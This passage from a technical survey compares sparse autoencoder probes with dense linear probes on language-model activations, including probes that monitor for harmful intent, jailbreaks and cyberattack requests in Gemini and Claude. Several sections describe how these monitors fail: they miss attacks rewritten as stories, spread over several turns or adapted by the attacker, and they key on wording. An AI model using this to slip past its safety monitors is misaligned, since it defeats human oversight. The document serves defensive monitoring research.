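
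**Omission** is unavoidable when there are more features than latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that a 4,096-latent SAE trained on SynthSAEBench learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, which leaves 12,288 without a latent. Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average correction to its decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. With plain gradient descent, a feature active in 0.05% of examples therefore gets average corrections 800 times smaller than one active in 40%, for the same error. But omission probably contributes little to the gap between 0.88 and 0.974, because the probes were tested only on common features.

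Encoder error arises because the encoder computes each latent in one pass. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely, and the sprinkler less likely because rain would already explain the grass. How much less likely depends on all the evidence together, but an encoder always gives the roof the same weight.

Superposition makes this worse. In SynthSAEBench, an encoder direction has 768 entries, so in general it can be exactly perpendicular to at most 767 of the 16,383 other features, and some of the rest will always leak into the reading. A method that solves for the active features separately on each input only has to tell apart the 34 or so that are present.

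However, a logistic probe has the same form as an SAE encoder, and so the same limitation. These probes reached an F1 of 0.974, so on these features the limitation lowers F1 by at most 0.026. Most of the SAE's shortfall must come from the particular weights and thresholds it learned.

### New combinations of features

A fixed weighted sum may lose more accuracy when features occur together in combinations absent from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues presented a test of this at ICML 2026, again on synthetic activations. One typical setting has 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The label is whether the first feature's strength exceeds 0.5.

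In the training data, whenever the first feature is active, the nine other active features come from the first half of the list, but in the test data they all come from the second half. The first feature is active in every test example, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

They compared linear probes and SAEs with sparse coding, an older technique that has no encoder. Given a dictionary $W$ whose columns are feature directions, sparse coding finds the values $h$ for each activation $x$ by minimising

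$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-Wh\|^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

where the second term is an L1 penalty. An algorithm called FISTA does this in a hundred or more small steps. Each step adjusts all the values to reduce the reconstruction error and sets the smallest to zero, so a feature that looked active at first can drop out once others account for the evidence. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained the same kind of logistic classifier on the output of every method.

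With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. When it had to learn the dictionary, it did well only on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92%, against 83% for a linear probe. In a separate experiment with 100 features and at least 1,000 training examples, sparse coding scored 88% and the probe 68%. SAEs did worse than the probe in that experiment, however much data they had.

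In training, features from the second half of the list appear only when the first feature is inactive, so a classifier can learn to treat them as evidence against the label. These features are then present in every test example. Part of the probe's loss could therefore come from this spurious correlation rather than the new combinations. Real training data may or may not contain a correlation as strong.

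To test whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was responsible, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery of the true features, measured as a correlation, mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. TopK SAEs were an exception on small problems, at about 0.87. They conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle. The encoder also matters somewhat, since replacing it gave consistent gains in their fuller results, especially on new combinations.

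Sparse coding has the same difficulty on larger problems. At 5,000 features, neither method found the right directions, and at 10,000, sparse coding with a learned dictionary fell behind the linear probe. A language model presumably has far more features than that.

Solving for each input can make a bad dictionary harder to notice. SynthSAEBench includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next. They had the best reconstructions of the five designs but poor F1 scores. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well. A flexible method can apparently find a combination of wrong directions that adds up to the right activation, so the training loss does little to correct them.

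On real activations the gains from sparse coding have been small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified eight text datasets using Gemma-2-2B, with these average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79% |
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

None of these datasets tests new combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so for natural-language concepts.

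Vafaii and colleagues combined per-input solving with a learning rule that compensates for some features being rare. On SynthSAEBench, their method recovered more features than the SAEs they tested, including the rare ones. On the 113 classification datasets, with about 524,000 latents, classifiers using a single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best conventional SAE trained on the same amount of data. The differences were smaller with five latents. They did not compare their method with dense probes, so it is unclear whether it would change the overall comparison between SAE features and dense probes.

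### Massive activations

SynthSAEBench's activations are all of roughly similar length, whereas many language models produce a few enormous values in a handful of dimensions, often on the first token. These massive activations act as attention sinks, which draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations.

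Massive activations distort SAE training because large values contribute most to reconstruction error. One latent along the dominant direction would be enough to reconstruct the component in that direction. However, a TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not their size, so it can do equally well with dozens of latents that each point partly in that direction and cancel each other out in other directions. In three of the models, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents this way on tokens with massive activations. Which latents it used depended on the random initialization.

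It also makes explained variance misleading. If the dominant direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{total unexplained}\approx(1-w_1)\times\text{unexplained in everything else}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the part of the activations that varies with the text accounts for only about 0.1% of the total variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the part that varies with the text.

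Their correction is to subtract the dominant direction from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and then add the direction back. This reduced the reconstruction error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. It also made the most important latents, those whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, far more consistent between training runs. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

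Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four standard classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. The correction changed average accuracy across the tasks by less than one percentage point in every model, with individual results ranging from 2.44 points worse to 3.13 points better. This is likely because only about 1% of the dictionary's latents reconstruct the dominant direction, so a probe that selects latents using labels can avoid them.

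Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain why SAE probes perform worse than dense ones. They matter even less for the main results on the 113 datasets, which used Gemma Scope. Among the ten models, the dominant directions were weakest in the Gemma 2 models, and the unexplained share in the released Gemma Scope SAEs was nearly the same whether or not the dominant direction was included.

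## Harmful intent in prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Tests on synthetic activations can show that an SAE misses features, but not how much this hurts performance on a task people care about. In a study published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE probes could detect harmful intent in prompts containing jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data. They chose this task because it could be scored objectively and SAEs had a realistic chance of an advantage. The linear probe was almost perfect and outperformed the SAE probes.

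### The prompts and the classifiers

The label describes what the user wants. A harmful prompt keeps its label even if the jailbreak gets the model to comply, so a classifier that only predicts refusals would do badly.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers removed formatting differences between the two collections, which they had noticed by inspecting SAE latents. They then added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, most of which ask the model to play a role. They also made harmless look-alikes by putting a harmful request inside an innocent instruction, such as one to count the request's words. The look-alikes still contain dangerous words, so a classifier can't succeed just by spotting those words.

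The out-of-distribution data drew on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, as well as harmless prompts that sound dangerous and an internal set of chat data. The researchers also reserved two of their six jailbreaks and two of their four innocent instructions for this set. Where they had jailbreaks of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

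All the classifiers read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model used for most of the 113-dataset tests. The researchers compared taking the maximum over all tokens with reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Taking the maximum worked slightly better. They suspect the difference was small because the model gathers its information about harm at the end of the prompt.

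### Results

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The researchers had not expected it to generalize so well.

Probes on a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training data. Probes on 2 to 50 latents closed most of the gap once they had at least five. With about 20, they fitted the training data and were almost perfect on new examples of the same kind. But they lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the unfamiliar data. The researchers had predicted the opposite for good SAEs. Choosing latents by mean difference or by L1 regression gave similar results, so the selection method probably doesn't explain the larger drop in accuracy.

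Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because of their training data. Google had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for its chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies, so these SAEs might lack latents for things that matter mainly in conversations. The researchers trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. In some cases, the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe on the unfamiliar data.

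Further changes to the fine-tuning made no clear difference. The researchers tried resetting some latents so they could learn something new, and adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's data. They caution that their setup may be too noisy to detect small improvements.

The linear probe's score was so close to perfect that no SAE probe could have beaten it by more than about 0.001, so the best realistic outcome for SAEs was a tie. The study also covers only one concept, one model and two unseen jailbreaks, so Smith and colleagues do not extend its result to all unfamiliar data.

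### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse probe can fail because it reads too few latents, or because the SAE's latents don't contain the information. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues ran each activation $x$ through the SAE and trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. This probe has no limit on the number of latents, since every active latent contributes to $\hat{x}$. It lacks only the reconstruction error $e=x-\hat{x}$. The table shows how much lower its AUROC is than that of a probe on the original activations.

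| SAE | Training data | New examples of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The Gemma Scope reconstruction keeps almost everything needed to classify familiar prompts, but loses some of the information that identifies harmful intent in unfamiliar ones. The original probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs, while the probe on the reconstruction does so in about 49. Validation data would not have revealed this difference.

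Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of this loss but closed about half the gap for SAE probes. It may therefore have helped mostly by concentrating the relevant information in fewer latents, without restoring much of what the SAE had discarded.

The test doesn't show why the information is missing. The SAE might drop the relevant direction on every prompt, while the probe compensates on familiar data by using other cues. Or the SAE might reconstruct jailbroken prompts badly because they differ so much from its training text. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure how much $w\cdot e$, the error's contribution to the original probe's score, changes between familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

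### Four explanations and a change of direction

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for why the sparse probes failed, and suspect that several are true. Three contradict assumptions behind the original case for sparse probes: harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly, and spurious cues may have their own latents. The fourth is that the SAE's dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.

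The reconstruction test is direct evidence that some information is missing from the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. It is less clear whether harmful intent is a simple function of a few concepts. The linear probe transferred well to prompts from other collections, which suggests that "harmful" doesn't just reflect the opinions of one group of labellers. However, the linear probe could be adding up dozens of concepts, which a sparse probe can't do.

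Removing the latents for spurious cues brought only small gains in the 113-dataset study, though it should help if those cues are the main problem. In the harmful-intent study, the researchers had already removed several such cues from the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

Better SAE training might fix unclean or missing concepts, but it would not help if the things people want to detect are not combinations of a few of the model's concepts.

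The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They describe the harmful-intent result as disheartening but not enough by itself to justify the change. Other groups had reported similar failures in classification, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the clear successes were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. The team turned to other work, including comparing models with each other and studying models built to behave deceptively.

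They still planned to use SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main faults. They advised others to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones. The earlier example of a label that depends on the sum of twenty values illustrates this. The latents in that example are perfect, but the best one alone predicts the label correctly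 only 57% of the time.

A reader of the study added that the labels may not match the model's own concept. A reader of the 113-dataset study had made the same point. If the labels don't match, an SAE that correctly finds the model's concept scores lower, even though that concept may be more useful for understanding the model's behaviour. The reader suggested testing SAEs on predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

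Marks also counts a linear probe as an interpretability method only if someone uses the direction it finds. In his view, a probe used only as a classifier is an ordinary machine-learning baseline, so its win should lower expectations for interpretability in general, not just for SAEs. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use.

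Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that he had changed his mind because of many results together. He also defended the task, arguing that if the case for SAEs is that they are practical, they should help with things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with SAE probes that were slightly worse, but thought the size of the gap was "a bad look for SAEs". He thought it implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs were poor.

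Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it does not apply to the reconstruction test. That test lets the probe use every latent, and a perfect SAE would have lost nothing. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular. The loss of 0.048 in the reconstruction test is therefore better evidence against these SAEs than the sparse probes' losses are.

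In a later comment, another co-author of the study said that SAEs, like clustering algorithms, can be useful for a first look at a model or dataset, but that a supervised method will probably work better once someone has a hypothesis. Marks largely agreed and said he had already been treating SAEs that way.

### Do probes detect harm or familiar wording?

Linear probes may be further from ready for use as monitors than an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks suggests. In *False Sense of Security*, published six months after that result, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmless and one harmful collection of prompts at a time, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. One probe on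 Gemma-3-27B missed every prompt in HarmBench.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each type of prompt, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 8 for familiar harmful ones. A threshold of 4 separates them almost perfectly. If unfamiliar harmful prompts have a mean of 2, the probe catches only 2.3% of them at that threshold, although its AUROC is still 0.92. A monitor's operators could correct this with a new threshold, but only if they have some labelled examples of the unfamiliar prompts.

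The training data probably matters more. Wang and colleagues trained their probes without jailbreaks or harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so wording alone could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The probe that missed all of HarmBench was trained on ForbiddenQuestions. According to Smith and colleagues, the HarmBench prompts are all instructions, while Alpaca includes questions. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could partly learn to treat questions as harmful, and would then miss harmful instructions.

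Wang and colleagues confirmed that their probes depend heavily on wording. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of another set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

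They also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data. The familiar test was therefore too easy to show whether a probe detects harm, although this result does not establish that the probe and the word-count classifier use the same cues.

When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections of prompts. The information was therefore available somewhere in these models, but probes trained on one pair of datasets did not learn to use it.

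In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a broader test with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, including attacks hidden in emails and documents. He trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Classifier and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, familiar datasets | 0.996 |
| Linear probe, unseen datasets | 0.912 |
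| Logistic regression on SAE latents, unseen datasets | 0.838 |

The linear probe is far from perfect, but it still beats the SAE latents. The probe used layer 31 and the SAE used layer 27, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a linear probe at layer 27 did slightly better than one at layer 31. Across four models, the linear probes' AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points on unseen datasets.

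Fomin also measured how much each latent's weight depends on particular datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, then its retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A latent with a retention near 1 plays about the same role in the classifier whichever dataset is left out. A retention near or below zero marks a latent whose usefulness came largely from one dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the top latents were shortcuts of this kind. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time from the latents, compared with 89% from the raw activations.

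This supports the idea that spurious cues have good dedicated latents. In the final test, 11 of the 17 datasets each had a single label for all their prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the answer. But the shortcuts may not cause the losses on unseen data. In a later paper, Fomin and co-authors describe the earlier results as showing that the shortcuts do not account for the gap.

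That later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), tests a way to improve the linear probe that takes little compute. David and Fomin follow the user's prompt with a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's reply to the user doesn't change. On nine datasets with harmful prompts, each left out of training in turn, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already close to its ceiling.

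Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". The improvement therefore can't come from giving the model a definition of harm. David and Fomin claim only that the classification format makes their probe's readings transfer better between datasets, not that the probe detects true harmfulness.

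### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of them had also worked on the harmful-intent study. These requests are difficult to detect because harmless security questions and ordinary programming requests can look much the same. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

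The team trained mostly on short prompts and tested on several kinds of unfamiliar data. These included attacks inside very long prompts, which contained large amounts of code, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. In the table, a "miss" is an attack that the classifier failed to flag.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
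|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Pooling explains most of the differences on long prompts. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes only 1/9,000 of the mean. Taking the maximum over tokens solves this, but it also lets any single token in a harmless prompt cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would set off the alarm 59% of the time.

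The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. A harmful passage can therefore stand out in a long prompt, while a single odd token has less influence. The ordinary attention probe could also handle long prompts if it was trained on them, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

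The 70.5% figure probably understates how well linear probes can perform. On open datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues. The team attributes this to training settings chosen for much larger probes. The jailbreak result may therefore reflect poor training as well as the limits of linear probes.

None of the classifiers is secure against a determined attacker. The selected probe missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks and about a quarter of the attacks spread over several conversation turns. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The study shows that supervised probes can be useful in a product, but it did not compare them with SAEs, so it is not evidence that latents would have done worse there.

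### When harmful prompts are rare

Most users of a chatbot are not trying to do anything harmful, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the monitor catches a share $r$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 95% of harmful prompts, it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful prompts in a million.

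| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The selected Gemini probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every attack. Kramár and colleagues account for this by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds.

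Small differences in AUROC can matter a great deal at such low false-alarm rates. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, the share of harmful prompts caught at a false-alarm rate $f$ is

$$r=\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})-\Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Applied to the AUROCs on unfamiliar data, this gives:

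| Classifier | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, linear probe | 0.999 | 98% | 74% |
| Smith and colleagues, probe on the SAE reconstruction | 0.951 | 51% | 8% |
| Fomin, linear probe | 0.912 | 34% | 4% |
| Fomin, SAE latents | 0.838 | 18% | 1% |

These figures are rough because real scores are not exactly normal, and the extremes matter most here. They suggest that the 0.048 lost in the reconstruction could make a usable monitor nearly useless. Performance also depends heavily on the test data, since by these estimates the linear probe in the broader test would catch very little at the stricter setting.

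Instead of one strict threshold, companies can use a cascade, where a probe screens every prompt and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The probe's false alarms then use some computing time instead of wrongly blocking a user. In the Gemini study, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash.

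Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a similar system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors the model's replies as well as the prompts. A linear probe on activations from all layers selects exchanges for a classifier based on a small language model to check. In December 2025 they ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the full system's flags could be correct.

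In a separate test on recorded jailbreaks, a linear probe did almost as well as the small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore keep the probe's score in the second stage, where they weight it slightly more than the language model's.

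## Tasks on which classifiers built on latents did better

Four groups have reported that classifiers built on latents outperformed classifiers built on raw activations. The groups were at Anthropic, OpenAI, Harvard and its partner hospitals, and Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In three of the four studies, much of the advantage depended on how the researchers combined information from different tokens.

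### Prompts about biological weapons

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They trained on synthetic prompts, at least 300 of them harmful, and tested on several synthetic sets and one set written by people. They used the middle layer of a small 18-layer research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. For each latent and each entry of the raw activation, they took either the value at the last token or the maximum over the whole prompt.

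When the classifiers used maximum activations, latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. Latents had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, classifiers built on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and misranked 4 in 100 pairs of prompts, while those built on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.90 and misranked 10 in 100. The SAE used in this test was trained on a mix of text that was 90% biology.

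On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better than latents in the Sonnet experiment. In the smaller model, using the last token worked better than taking the maximum across tokens. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the maximum encouraged overfitting, because it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

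Scores on the synthetic sets came partly from a shortcut. One latent that strongly predicted "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. When the researchers removed it and retrained the classifier, scores fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human-written one. They then added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and both the latent classifier and the raw classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The raw classifier had learned the same shortcut, but its largest weights led the researchers only to polite phrases such as "thanks so much for your help", which fooled neither classifier. Using latents therefore made the shortcut easier to find but did not prevent it.

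The reconstruction error also contained a lot of the relevant information. A classifier trained on the error alone did about as well as one trained on the latents or the raw activations. Where latents had done worse, adding the error classifier's prediction to them eliminated the difference. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty makes latents too small, which leaves part of every feature in the error.

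### Why the maximum suits latents

A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum over a text can be read simply as the feature's peak strength. If a latent for dangerous pathogens has a value of 3 on one token of a text and zero on the other 199, the maximum is 3. In a text that never mentions pathogens, the maximum is zero.

An entry of a raw activation is rarely zero and mixes many concepts. Suppose its values across tokens are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its maximum over 200 tokens then averages about 2.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 between texts. If a mention of pathogens raises the entry by 0.5 on one token, the average maximum rises by only about 0.005, because some other token is usually higher. A probe could combine many such entries, but each has lost nearly all of its signal. The maxima of different entries also come from different tokens,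 so the pooled vector usually matches no single token's activation.

If the topic instead raises the entry by 0.5 on all 200 tokens, the maximum rises by the full 0.5. That is larger than the maximum's standard deviation of 0.4, whereas a shift of 0.5 at the last token is only half the standard deviation of 1 there. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that the maximum also helped raw activations on their synthetic prompts, which were about biology throughout, while later studies found that it helped little or did harm.

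The maximum has the same cost for latents as for the Gemini probes, since a single wrongly active token can cause a false alarm.

### Attention-pooled probes as a baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues argued that a fair comparison requires a different kind of pooling for raw activations. They used the attention-pooled probe introduced earlier, in which one learned vector, $q$, sets each token's weight and another, $v$, scores the weighted average of the activations. If $q$ is zero, every token counts equally and the result is a linear probe on the mean activation. In a 1,000-token text, if the dot product of one token's activation with $q$ is 7 higher than any other token's, that token gets at least 52% of the weight. With a lead of 10, it gets at least 95%.

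Both vectors can point in any direction, so individual entries don't have to be meaningful for the probe to work. It has about twice as many weights as an ordinary linear probe and needs no SAE. Unlike logistic regression, it may reach a different solution from each random starting point, so researchers sometimes average several copies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three copies.

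Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes on 128 latents with dense probes on 60 datasets chosen randomly from their collection of 113. When both probes used only last-token values, the SAE probe won 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probe used the maximum over tokens and the dense probe still used only the last token, the SAE probe won 19.6% of the time. They then added attention-pooled probes to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of datasets in the paper's detailed results, rather than out of 60.

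The AUROCs on individual tasks show where pooling matters:

| Task | Dense probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum over tokens | Dense probe, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is a tweet hateful? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is a New York place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Is the second sentence neither implied nor contradicted by the first? | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

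On the first three tasks, a dense probe can match or exceed the latents' improvement by using more tokens, so comparing only the first two columns would give the latents too much credit. On the last two, the maximum does badly, probably because the answer depends on how parts of the text relate, which the model has computed only by the end of the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues make a strong case against a general advantage for latents, but they don't settle Anthropic's result. They had no access to the bioweapons prompts, and acknowledge that this dataset could be one of the few on which latents do better. They also used learned pooling only for the classifiers built on dense activations, although Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds.

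### Toxic text and other safety tasks

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a larger advantage in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma 2 models and the public Gemma Scope SAEs on tasks that included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic text in five languages. They used all the latents in the dictionary, up to 131,000, instead of selecting a few. For each latent, they summed its values over all tokens in a text and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty then classified the text from these ones and zeros.

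One study compared a classifier built on latents with a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts. On toxicity, with between 10% and 100% of the training data, the study reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.85–0.90 for the classifier built on latents and 0.80–0.85 for the linear probe.

The appendix to the same paper shows almost no difference. For the original texts, the macro F1 scores for toxicity were:

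| Model and layer | SAE latents | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

Classifiers built on latents scored higher in three of these comparisons and lower in three. With the six results on translated texts included, they scored higher in seven of twelve, and their average lead is less than 0.001. The scores are lower than the headline ranges, probably because some classifiers were tested on a language they were not trained on.

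Transfer between languages was difficult. A classifier trained on English latents from Gemma 2 9B had an F1 of 0.888 on Russian, compared with 0.973 for one trained in Russian, and 0.592 on Chinese, compared with 0.856 for one trained in Chinese. The 20 most important latents for English and for Chinese overlapped by only 6%. This fits the earlier finding that a latent for "living room" mostly activates on the English phrase, and it is evidence that Anthropic's success with translated prompts does not generalise to all latents.

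Gallifant and colleagues also predicted whether Gemma 2 9B IT would answer factual questions correctly. Classifiers built on latents generally did better than the last-token probe. Those built on the 2B model's latents predicted the 9B model's success nearly as well as those built on the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. The researchers present this as a way for a small model to help oversee a larger one. The result may also mean that the classifiers mostly learned which questions are hard, which any competent model could represent.

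Kantamneni and colleagues object that these comparisons give the dense probe a single token but the SAE classifier all of them. They also tried converting latents to ones and zeros and found no significant benefit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the difference in results to pooling alone, since the two studies also differ in their choice of latents, classifier and baseline. A proper test would hold the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort fixed, and vary the other choices one at a time.

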